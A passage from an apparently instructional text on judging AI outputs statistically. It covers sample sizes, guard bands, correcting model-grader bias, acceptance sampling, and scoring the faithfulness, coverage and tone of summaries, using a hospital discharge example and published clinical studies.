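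It is better to choose a large enough sample at the start. The table shows roughly how many independent replies the shop needs for a system to have a 90% chance of passing, with a limit of 90% and a guard band set for 95% confidence.

| True share of acceptable replies | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 91% | 7,400 |
| 92% | 1,770 |
| 93% | 750 |
| 95% | 240 |

A model that is only slightly better than required therefore needs a large test to pass reliably. With 400 replies, a model whose true share is 92% would pass only about 40% of the time. The supplier may find it cheaper to improve the model than to pay for a larger test.

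*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies the same logic to government certification. An authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept, then certifies a system only if the upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher. The authority must also define the range of inputs the certificate covers, since a failure rate means little without that range.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, express the result as a single number adapted from a factory measure called the capability index. They tried the method on two industrial systems. One estimates the free space on an oil platform's deck from photographs, and it has to be within an expert's range for at least 70% of the images. For a lower limit, the index is

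(observed rate − limit) / (observed rate − lower end of its 95% confidence interval)

An index below 1 means the interval extends past the limit, so the system isn't acceptable. For the shop's 92%, the index is about 0.75 with 400 replies and 1.5 with 1,600. With 3,000 replies it would be just over 2, which Albertini and colleagues label "excellent", although the model would be no better. The factory version divides by the spread of the products, which doesn't shrink when inspectors measure more of them. The new index shows how sure the tester can be that a system meets its limit, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a measure of how good the system is.

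### Ten replies to the same complaint

All these calculations assume that the replies are independent. Suppose the shop saves time by having the model answer 40 complaints ten times each. If a complaint is confusing, most of the ten replies to it may be bad, so the 400 replies contain less information than replies to 400 different complaints.

The usual correction replaces the number of replies with a smaller, effective number:

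effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of replies, *m* is the number per complaint, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar the verdicts on one complaint are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different complaints, and 1 if all the replies to each complaint get the same verdict. With a ρ of 0.1, the 400 replies count as 400/1.9, or about 211, independent replies. The guard band grows from 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the acceptance limit rises to 93.4%.

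More replies to the same complaints help less and less:

| Test | Effective number | Guard band | Does 92% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 complaints, one reply each | 400 | 2.5 points | No |
| 40 complaints, 10 replies each | 211 | 3.4 points | No |
| 40 complaints, 40 replies each | 327 | 2.7 points | No |
| 160 complaints, 10 replies each | 842 | 1.7 points | Yes |

With 40 complaints and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number cannot exceed 40/0.1, or 400, however many times the model answers each complaint.

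The shop can avoid estimating ρ by treating each complaint as one measurement. It calculates the share of acceptable replies for each of the 40 complaints, finds the standard deviation of those 40 shares, and divides that by √40 to get the standard error. A standard deviation of 13 points gives a standard error of 2.1 points and, again, a guard band of 3.4 points. The same method works for several messages from one conversation or several summaries of one document.

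### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have treated the employees' verdicts as correct. If a model grader gives the verdicts instead, its errors can push the observed rate up or down, and a larger sample won't cancel them out. OIML's guide assumes that testers correct for all known systematic errors before they apply a guard band, so the shop has to correct for the grader's bias first.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. Suppose the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.70, so it rarely rejects a good reply but passes 30% of the bad ones. If it passes 92% of the model's replies, then

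true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.62 / 0.69 = 89.9%

which is below the limit. For 1,000 replies, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Grader fails | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 899 | 101 | 1,000 |

The extremes show why the formula makes sense. This grader would pass 30% of the replies from a model that wrote only bad ones, and 99% of the replies from a perfect model. The observed 92% is 62 points into that 69-point range.

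The correction comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows that the direction of the bias depends on what share of the outputs is acceptable. The shop's grader overstates that share when it is below about 97%. Above that, the grader understates it, because bad replies are so rare that the grader wrongly rejects more good replies than it wrongly passes bad ones.

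The shop can only estimate sensitivity and specificity, by having people label some replies that the model also grades. This adds two more sources of uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate from *n* replies, θ the corrected rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of labeled replies that are acceptable and unacceptable, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

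With 1,600 graded replies and 100 labeled replies of each kind, this comes to 1.8 points. The standard error of the uncorrected rate is only 0.7 points, so a report that omits the correction gives a biased rate and understates its uncertainty. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples. With their adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 87% to 95%, so the result is again inconclusive.

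Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the calculation around and move the limit instead of the result. They work with failure rates, but the same steps apply to the shop's pass rates:

1. A model with exactly 90% acceptable replies would get a pass from this grader 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 92.1% of the time. This is the tolerance limit on the grader's scale.
2. The guard band has to cover the sample of 1,600 and both sets of labels. It comes to about 2.0 points.
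3. The grader must therefore pass at least 94.1% of the replies.

If employees' verdicts were the standard, 91.2% would have been enough. Even if the model graded an unlimited number of replies, the acceptance limit would fall only to 93.8%, because the rest of the guard band comes from uncertainty in the labels.

### When the correction goes wrong

A team that has people to label replies might do as well to use their verdicts directly. If it labels 200 replies at random, only about 20 will be unacceptable, which leaves the grader's specificity very uncertain. The corrected rate from 1,600 graded replies then has a standard error of 2.0 points, barely better than the 2.1 points from the 200 human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues compared seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and found that human verdicts alone were more precise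 than any of them. On an easier benchmark, a corrected model grader did better than human verdicts alone.

The correction can be useless when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model grader to check whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For one catalog, the researchers had only three labeled examples of titles that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labeling form also showed people the grader's verdict, which may have biased their labels toward it.

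Labels can also go out of date when the model under test changes. According to Lee and colleagues, the shop can keep its estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity if a new model writes more or fewer acceptable replies, as long as those two rates stay the same. But if a more persuasive model lowered the specificity from 0.70 to 0.50, an observed pass rate of 92% would mean a true rate of 85.7%.

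Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting for a grader's errors can make a wrong result worse. Two model graders marked answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind. The 95% interval for that gap, 19 to 49 points, excluded zero, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

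The problem was that the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. The shop's grader has a value of 0.69, so errors are magnified much less, but the shop should recheck the value for each new model.

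Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts on a model's own outputs. It then adjusts them according to how the grader's pass rate on those outputs differs from its pass rate on the rest. The adjustment is small when the grader is poor. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the 1978 formula. No correction could fully make up for the weak grader in the biology test. PPI++ put Gemma ahead there, but by 14.9 points, and the interval still missed the true difference.

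A useful report on a model-graded test therefore states the corrected rate, both error rates with their confidence intervals, the number of labels, and whether the labels came from the same model. Even a correct overall rate doesn't show which 30 of the 920 passing replies are bad.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories often judge a delivery by inspecting a sample and accepting the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. This practice, called acceptance sampling, suits AI outputs that either pass or fail.

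A sampling plan starts from two levels of quality. The acceptable quality limit is the highest average defect rate that the buyer will routinely tolerate. The limiting quality is a defect rate so high that the buyer wants to reject the lot nearly every time. According to *Optimum Multiple Sampling Plan Based on the Process Capability Index $C_{py}$* (2026), the maker and the buyer agree on both levels, and on the risk each will bear, before they choose a plan.

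Suppose the shop sets the acceptable quality limit at 2% unacceptable replies and the limiting quality at 10%. It grades 65 replies and accepts the model if at most three are unacceptable. If the true rate of unacceptable replies is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* among the 65 is

(number of ways to choose k replies from 65) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁵⁻ᵏ

and the chance of acceptance is the sum for *k* from 0 to 3. At 10%, the four terms are 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.7% and 6.4%, so the consumer's risk is 10%. At 2%, they are 26.9%, 35.7%, 23.3% and 10.0%. The model passes 95.9% of the time, and the producer's risk is 4.1%.

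These risks are defined differently from those in the resistor example. The consumer's risk is now the chance that a model at the limiting quality passes, however rare such models may be, whereas before it was the share of all resistors that were bad and passed.

An operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance for every possible defect rate. For this plan, some points on it are:

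| True rate of unacceptable replies | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model passes | 99.6% | 96% | 59% | 32% | 10% | 0.8% |

A pass is fairly good evidence that fewer than 10% of the replies are unacceptable. It doesn't show that the rate is as low as 2%, since a model with a 5% rate passes 59% of the time. That model fails the other 41% of the time, even though it comfortably meets the shop's requirement. With a plan this small, the maker has to do far better than the limit to be sure of passing.

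The earlier test is also a sampling plan, which passes a model if at most 30 of 400 replies are unacceptable. A model that gives unacceptable replies at the 10% limit has about a 5% chance of passing, which is the consumer's risk. A model with a 5% rate passes about 99% of the time. The extra 335 replies reduce both the consumer's risk and the risk of failing an acceptable model.

Testing in several stages can save some of that work. The tester stops early if the first sample is very good or very bad, and takes another only if the result is unclear. This is a legitimate way to retest, unlike drawing new batches until one passes, because the designer calculates the risks for all the stages together.

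*Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that when testing destroys the items tested, a factory lot can meet its limit before sampling and miss it afterward, because some of the good items are gone. Grading a reply doesn't destroy it, but the shop's replies don't come in clearly bounded lots. One week's replies are a reasonable sample of the next week's only while the model, its instructions and the kinds of complaint stay the same. A new product line or a holiday rush may make the old result unreliable.

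### No failures in 300 replies

For serious errors, a team usually hopes to find none at all. Suppose employees check 300 replies and find no false promises. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of no false promises in *n* independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is very close to

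3 / n

If a check of n replies finds no false promises, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false promises is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly). For 300 replies the bound is 1%, so a shop that sends 10,000 replies a year could still be making up to 100 false promises a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the shop would need to check about 3,000 replies and find no false promises. If it finds one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 replies.

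The same reasoning gives the smallest possible test of the shop's 90% requirement. If 29 replies in a row are acceptable, the shop can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 90%. But a model with 95% acceptable replies would pass this test only 23% of the time, so the small sample mainly suits a shop that doesn't mind rejecting good models.

A model grader weakens the result further because it can miss errors. If it catches only 70% of false promises, finding none in 300 replies shows only that the true rate is below 3/(300 × 0.70), or 1.4%. When errors are rare but very harmful, the shop may learn more by deliberately searching for them, using complaints designed to make the model promise too much. This can reveal a problem, but the share of failures found is a poor estimate of how often the model fails on ordinary complaints.

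### Which AI qualities have a true value

The guide applies to a single measurable property with what OIML calls "an essentially unique true value". A can, for example, has one bursting strength, however well anyone measures it. AI outputs vary in how closely they meet this condition.

| Quality | Is there a true value? |
|---|---|
| Delay of a noise suppressor in milliseconds | Yes |
| Share of replies that state the right refund | Yes, for a defined set of complaints |
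| Word error rate over a month of calls | Yes, once the rules for transcribing are fixed |
| Average listener rating of a recording | Yes, for a defined group of listeners and listening conditions |
| Rubric score of one reply | Only if competent graders would nearly all agree on it |
| Warmth of one reply | No |

In the first four cases, a guard band works much as it does for the can once the tester has defined the quantity. An average listener rating is a definite number even when listeners disagree, because it describes the group as a whole. A guard band can't help with judging the warmth of a single reply, because the doubt there arises from the word "warm" being vague.

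Rubric levels are in between, and UKAS treats similar judgments in two ways. In one example, an inspector classifies how much a cloth has faded, from "none" to "total". UKAS considers it meaningless to calculate an uncertainty for "moderate", and instead has the laboratory report how often the inspector misclassifies reference samples. The shop's equivalent is to test its graders regularly on replies with agreed scores.

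In another example, an inspector rates a cloth's color fastness by comparing it with a numbered scale, and levels 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 are acceptable. Suppose the rating is right half the time, one step too high a quarter of the time, and one step too low a quarter of the time. A cloth rated 2.0 is then certainly acceptable, but one rated 1.5 has only a 75% chance of being acceptable. If a grader made errors in the same pattern, a reply that scored exactly 3 when the floor is 3 would also have a 75% chance of meeting the floor. To be 95% sure, the shop would have to require a 4, which is a very wide guard band on a five-point scale. The calculation also assumes that each reply has a true level, which is plausible for factual accuracy but much less so for tone.

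The guide also covers only one property at a time, and most AI requirements involve several. Čop warns that a general statement that a sample conforms can mislead when the laboratory measured several properties. Requiring a pass on every property also adds false rejects, as with the noise suppressor tested in six conditions. The shop can reduce these false rejects by using larger samples, or by applying strict guard bands only to the properties where a false accept does real harm.

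Even the share of acceptable replies has a true value only after someone has defined "acceptable". Suppose one manager would accept 93% of the model's replies and another only 87%. Grading 40,000 replies would measure both figures almost exactly, but with the limit at 90%, the model would still pass by one manager's standard and fail by the other's. The shop should settle on one definition before it pays for a larger sample.

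## Judging summaries

A definition of an "acceptable" summary has to cover at least four qualities: faithfulness, coverage, length and readability. Faithfulness means that the summary contains nothing the source doesn't support, and coverage means that it leaves out nothing important. Readability is how easily the intended reader can find and understand what matters.

Improving one of these can make another worse. Suppose a hospital team meets to plan a patient's discharge, and the doctor's notes read as follows:

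> Mr. Hall, 71, is recovering from pneumonia and can go home on Friday. His kidneys got worse on Tuesday, so we stopped ramipril, his blood pressure tablet. His family doctor should repeat the kidney blood test in a week and restart ramipril only if his kidneys have recovered. The chest X-ray showed a shadow, probably from the infection, and he needs another X-ray in six weeks to check that it has gone. Priya will order a walking frame today. Tom will call Mr. Hall's daughter, who can collect him after 2 pm.

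A language model might summarize these 92 words in any of three ways:

| | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | Mr. Hall is recovering from pneumonia and can go home on Friday. | 12 |
| Summary 2 | Mr. Hall goes home on Friday after pneumonia. The team stopped ramipril because his kidneys got worse. His family doctor should repeat the kidney test in a week, restart ramipril only if his kidneys have recovered, and arrange another chest X-ray in six weeks to check that a shadow has gone. Priya will order a walking frame today, and Tom will call his daughter, who can collect him after 2 pm. | 71 |
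| Summary 3 | Mr. Hall goes home on Friday after pneumonia. His family doctor should repeat the blood test in a week and restart ramipril. Priya will order a walking frame today, and Tom will call his daughter, who can collect him after 2 pm. | 42 |

Summary 1 is faithful, short and easy to read, but a family doctor who relied on it would not know that Mr. Hall needs tests. Summary 2 covers everything important and is about three-quarters as long as the notes. Summary 3 is much shorter, partly because it drops the condition for restarting ramipril. A doctor who followed it might restart the drug while Mr. Hall's kidneys were still too weak. Summary 3 also leaves out the second X-ray, which could reveal a tumor.

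Discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital show a similar trade-off. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 summaries by doctors with versions that GPT-4o wrote for the same patients. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204. Clinicians who didn't know the author rated the model's summaries lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both, but the equal totals hid a difference in trust. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries in routine care and only 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the doctors'.

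In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, longer notes tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83. Length may not be the cause, because the notes came from two versions of the scribe software, one of which wrote about twice as much as the other.

### Checking claim by claim

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to split the summary into single claims, test each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports. Language models can do both the splitting and the testing. In *MaxIM* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite splits the text and GPT-4.1 tests the claims. For Summary 3, the result might be:

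| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Mr. Hall had pneumonia. | Yes |
| Mr. Hall goes home on Friday. | Yes |
| Mr. Hall's family doctor should repeat the blood test in a week. | Yes |
| Mr. Hall's family doctor should restart ramipril. | No, only if his kidneys have recovered |
| Priya will order a walking frame today. | Yes |
| Tom will call Mr. Hall's daughter. | Yes |
| Mr. Hall's daughter can collect him after 2 pm. | Yes |

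The source supports six of the seven claims, or 86%.

That figure depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. If each sentence counts as one claim, the share falls to two out of three, or 67%, because under the usual rule a claim fails if any part of it is unsupported. *CLATTER* (2025) includes this rule in its instructions. If the times for the blood test and the walking frame count as separate claims, the share rises to eight out of nine, or 89%. Two summaries are therefore comparable only if the tester splits both the same way.

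A bad split can also hide an error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both claims would count as supported even if the source gave his year of birth as 1989.

Other splits introduce errors. "Tom will call his daughter" is clear in Summary 3, but on its own it seems to be about Tom's daughter. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a repair step for pronouns, which turns "He received the Nobel Prize" into a claim about Albert Einstein. Separating conditions is more dangerous. A program that splits Summary 2's advice into "The family doctor should restart ramipril" and "His kidneys have recovered" turns one correct statement into two unsupported ones. The instructions in *LOOMSUM* (2026) are meant to prevent this by keeping linked claims together, even across sentences.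 They also forbid omitting claims that seem unimportant or hard to verify.

Even when a summary is split perfectly into claims, the share of correct claims gives every claim equal weight. One AI-written summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". If that summary had contained 50 claims and no other errors, it would have scored 98%, even though the wrong word could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment.

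Inferences are harder to classify. According to the notes, Mr. Hall needs a second X-ray. Summary 2 adds that the family doctor should arrange it. This inference is reasonable because he will be at home by then. But if the hospital normally books such X-rays itself, he may end up with two appointments, or none if the family doctor assumes the hospital has booked it.

A plausible inference can be wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of a diabetes drug because the diabetes was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. A rule against every inference the source doesn't state would catch this error but also reject many reasonable inferences.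 That rule makes sense for a discharge summary, where a wrong reason can affect treatment. For a meeting digest, the tester could instead mark inferences as supported, contradicted or not stated, and have a person review those marked not stated.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses true statements that mislead by omission. The notes support every claim in Summary 1, so it scores 100%, higher than Summary 3, but a family doctor could reasonably take it to mean that Mr. Hall needs no further care. A model could get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence about every patient, so the tester needs a separate measure of coverage.

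### Scoring coverage from a list of key points

To measure coverage, the tester starts with a list of the points a good summary of the source should include, then counts how many of them each summary contains. People who know the intended use should write the list before seeing the summaries.

Mr. Hall's family doctor needs six points: the pneumonia, the date he goes home, why the team stopped ramipril, the blood test, the condition for restarting the drug, and the second X-ray. The hospital team needs four: the date, the walking frame, the call to his daughter, and the time she can collect him.

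| | Family doctor's list | Hospital team's list |
|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Summary 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Summary 3 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

Summary 3 has perfect coverage for one reader and leaves out half of what the other needs.

People also draw up different lists for the same use. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those. *CARE* (2026), which describes software that flags likely errors in medical summaries, reports a similar disagreement for short visit notes. Its measure of missed important content was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. Neither figure is precise, because each dataset had only 15 or 16 annotated documents.

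Clinicians may disagree because they treat different kinds of patients or assume different things about what the reader already knows or can look up. Using one doctor's summary as the list doesn't solve the problem. Dua and colleagues point out that such a summary can leave out useful facts from the notes, so a model may lose points for including them.

If two experts disagree, the team can require only the points both list and treat the rest as desirable. In *OmitEHR*, this would leave an average of 2.8 required points missing from each summary, compared with 5.6 if either clinician's opinion were enough. The shorter list is easier to defend to a supplier. However, only one expert may have noticed a serious risk, so the two should discuss the points they disagree on before dropping any.

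A fixed form leaves less room for disagreement. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* uses a rubric, designed by clinicians, that divides the discharge summaries of newborns in intensive care into fields. A model grader compares each field with the full chart and classifies failures as omissions, unsupported assertions or contradictions. The form works well for information that every patient's summary should contain, but it can't have a field for everything that might matter for a particular patient.

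### Errors graded by harm

Clinical studies offer the best evidence on what these errors do, because doctors in several of them graded each error by the harm it could cause. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors compare every sentence in each of 450 medical consultation notes with the transcript. The doctors marked anything unsupported as a hallucination, and also marked relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

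| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A clinic that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

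These figures pool 18 experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the experiments tried a different prompt or workflow, so the figures don't describe one finished system. One early prompt accounted for 61 of the 286 major omissions. After several revisions, the same approach produced no major omissions in 25 notes and slightly fewer hallucinations, so better instructions can improve coverage without making a summary less faithful. But 25 notes are too few to rule out a major omission in as many as 12% of notes. All the researchers worked for a company that makes this kind of software.

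In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes from real visits with their own patients in 2024. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram was rated 2, and a wrong drug dose in the plan was rated 4. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5.

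Taylor and colleagues also gave each note a total score out of 4. An error of severity 5, the worst rating, subtracts only one point, so a note with a single such error scores 3. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with serious errors scored 3 or more.

The doctors were supposed to correct the drafts, but they made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes with editing records. Some of those notes may have needed none. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors should still measure how many errors remain after their review.

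Two other studies compared models with doctors on the same scale of potential harm, which runs from 0 to 7, with 4 meaning potential for permanent harm. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues studied the records that senior doctors write after first seeing patients with acute poisoning. To write these records, the models had to summarize earlier notes and produce a diagnosis and treatment plan.

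| Texts | Author | Quality score | Errors per text | Texts with harm score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | Language model | 3.67 of 5 | 2.91 | 1 of 100 |
| Hospital stays | Doctors | 3.77 of 5 | 1.82 | 0 of 100 |
| Poisoning records | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.14 of 25 | 2.56 | 8 of 256 |
| Poisoning records | GPT-5.1 | 23.30 of 25 | 2.31 | 5 of 256 |
| Poisoning records | Doctors | 23.86 of 25 | 1.38 | 2 of 256 |

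DeepSeek had the highest quality score among the poisoning records and the most records with potential for permanent harm. With so few harmful records, chance could explain the differences. The models' extra errors were mostly omissions, and both models made more than twice as many omissions as the doctors. Fabrications were about equally common in all three groups, with roughly one for every four records.

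### What the published error rates count

In late 2025 Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, had language models summarize more than 7,700 articles. Its detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best performer, and 13.6% of those by the more powerful Gemini 3 Pro. It flagged more than 10% of the summaries by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates were higher for long and complex articles. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current models.

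Vectara's figures are much higher than the 1.47% in Asgari and colleagues' study partly because they count something else. Vectara reports the share of summaries with a hallucination, and Asgari and colleagues report the share of sentences. Their notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors fell independently at 1.47% per sentence, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ = 35%

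Real errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower.

For omissions, the choice of denominator matters even more. Asgari and colleagues divided by the number of sentences in the transcript, including those that no note needs to mention. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) instead reports the share of clinically relevant findings that summaries left out. Across ten models, even with the best prompt, that share ranged from 45% to 62% for summaries of a patient's whole record, although hallucinations were rare. The two studies' tasks also differed, and a short summary of a long record has to leave out a great deal. That omission rate would be alarming only if the reader needed the missing findings.

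The checker also affects the rate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) try to make a model grader more reliable by showing it other summaries of the same source that people have marked for errors.

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. A buyer who wants to put one of these rates in a contract should first find out what the researchers counted, what they divided by, and who or what checked the summaries.

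### One summary, two specifications

Suppose the hospital could send the summary of Mr. Hall's meeting to his family doctor as a discharge summary, or to the people at the meeting as a digest. Each summary starts with 100 points and loses 4 for each minor error and 20 for each major one. A critical error fails it whatever the score.

| | Discharge summary | Meeting digest |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Family doctor, who will treat Mr. Hall | Hospital team, who were at the meeting |
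| Faithfulness | The patient's record supports every claim, with no unstated inferences | Tasks, names and times match the notes |
| Coverage | The family doctor's six points | The team's four points |
| Length | At most 200 words | At most half as long as the notes |
| Readability | An outside doctor understands every term | Each task has a named person |
| Minor error | Would not affect diagnosis or treatment | Leaves out something that others will handle, or breaks the length limit |
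| Major error | Could affect diagnosis or treatment | Misstates something that others will handle |
| Critical error | Wrong instruction about a medicine, or a missing test for a possible serious illness | Missing team task, or the wrong person or time for one |
| Pass mark | 85 | 70 |
| Share that must pass | 95%, with critical errors in at most 1% | 90% |

Summary 3 fails as a discharge summary and passes as a digest:

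| Flaw in Summary 3 | Discharge summary | Meeting digest |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the condition for restarting ramipril | Critical | Major, −20 |
| Leaves out the second X-ray | Critical | Minor, −4 |
| Doesn't explain why the team stopped ramipril | Major, −20 | No error |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass, with 76 points |

The missing condition is critical for the family doctor, who will decide about ramipril and has no other account of what the team agreed. The people at the meeting heard the condition, and none of them will restart the drug. The digest still loses 20 points for the omission because a colleague might repeat the mistake.

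The second X-ray is due long after the hospital team has finished treating Mr. Hall, so leaving it out of the summary doesn't change what they do that week. But if the family doctor never hears about it, a tumor could go unnoticed for months.

The family doctor also needs to know that ramipril was a problem because of Mr. Hall's kidneys. Summary 3 mentions only "the blood test", and although the team knows which test that is, the family doctor may not.

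The pass mark of 85 for the discharge summary allows three minor errors and no major ones, because its reader can't easily check anything. The digest can pass with one major error and two minor ones, since a team member who finds something odd can ask a colleague.

The limits for the whole system come partly from what doctors achieve. In Mehri and colleagues' study, both raters trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries, and in Zhu and colleagues' study, 0.8% of the doctors' records had potential for permanent harm. The models in those studies would have missed both limits, with 85.3% of summaries trusted and 2% to 3% of records potentially harmful, although the researchers' criteria differed from the hospital's. Confirming the 1% limit takes about 300 discharge summaries without a critical error, by the rule of three. The 90% limit for digests is a judgment about how many poor ones the team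 would tolerate.

Summary 3 passes only if the digest stays within the team. If a busy doctor pastes it into the discharge letter, it will contain two critical errors for the letter's reader. The hospital should therefore generate the letter separately, using the patient's record as the source.

Summary 2 is safer for both readers. It scores 96 as a digest, losing 4 points for length, and passes as a discharge summary if the record confirms that the family doctor is supposed to arrange the X-ray.

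## Judging tone

A good summary leaves out different things for different readers. Tone is harder to judge, because a reply can give two customers the facts they need and still hurt one of them.

Suppose a customer tells the shop, "You've charged me twice for my kettle." The model drafts this reply:

> Good news! You're right, we charged you twice, and we've refunded the extra $38. You'll have it within five working days. Thanks for spotting this, and enjoy your new kettle!

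Most people would be happy with that answer to a billing question. Suppose another customer writes, "I bought the kettle for my mother, who died on Sunday. I've just seen that you charged me twice." The same reply would still be accurate, complete and short, but the shop should never send it.

### Too little and too much

With word errors, noise and delay, less is always better, but tone can usually be wrong in two directions. "Duplicate charge refunded" is too cold for a grieving customer, while "Our hearts are breaking with yours" is too emotional coming from a shop. For someone with an ordinary billing question, the first is only a little curt, but the second is absurd. A tone requirement therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit, and these depend on the reader and the occasion.

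A warmth rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, would reward gushing. It is better to ask whether a reply is too cold, too effusive or about right. Suppose ten people rate a reply from −3 (far too cold) to 3 (far too effusive), and each accepts anything from −1 to 1. If five give −2 and five give 2, the average is 0, although nobody accepts the reply. The shop should instead count the people whose ratings fall within the limits. Taguchi's formula would also reveal the problem.

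A grader using a single scale for warmth can still miss the fault in the kettle reply. The reply is too cheerful and not sympathetic enough for the grieving customer, but a grader who has to combine the two in one score may rate its warmth about right.

### When judges still disagree after talking it over

Some disagreements about tone disappear once people talk, because one employee may simply have missed the sentence about the customer's mother. Others remain after discussion. One manager may find "We're so sorry for your loss" kind, while another finds it presumptuous from a company. To tell the two kinds apart, the shop can have each person judge a reply alone, discuss it with the others, and then judge it again. It can treat any remaining disagreement as a real difference in how people react.

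The shop can deal with that remaining disagreement in three ways. It can treat the majority's verdict as correct. It can record the share of people who accept the reply. Or it can ask people to tick every verdict they find reasonable, and allow any verdict that enough of them tick.

Suppose ten people judge five replies, and the shop uses their answers to choose between two model graders. Reply 5 is the cheerful reply to the grieving customer.

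| Reply | Accept it, if they must choose | Find "accept" reasonable | Find "reject" reasonable | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
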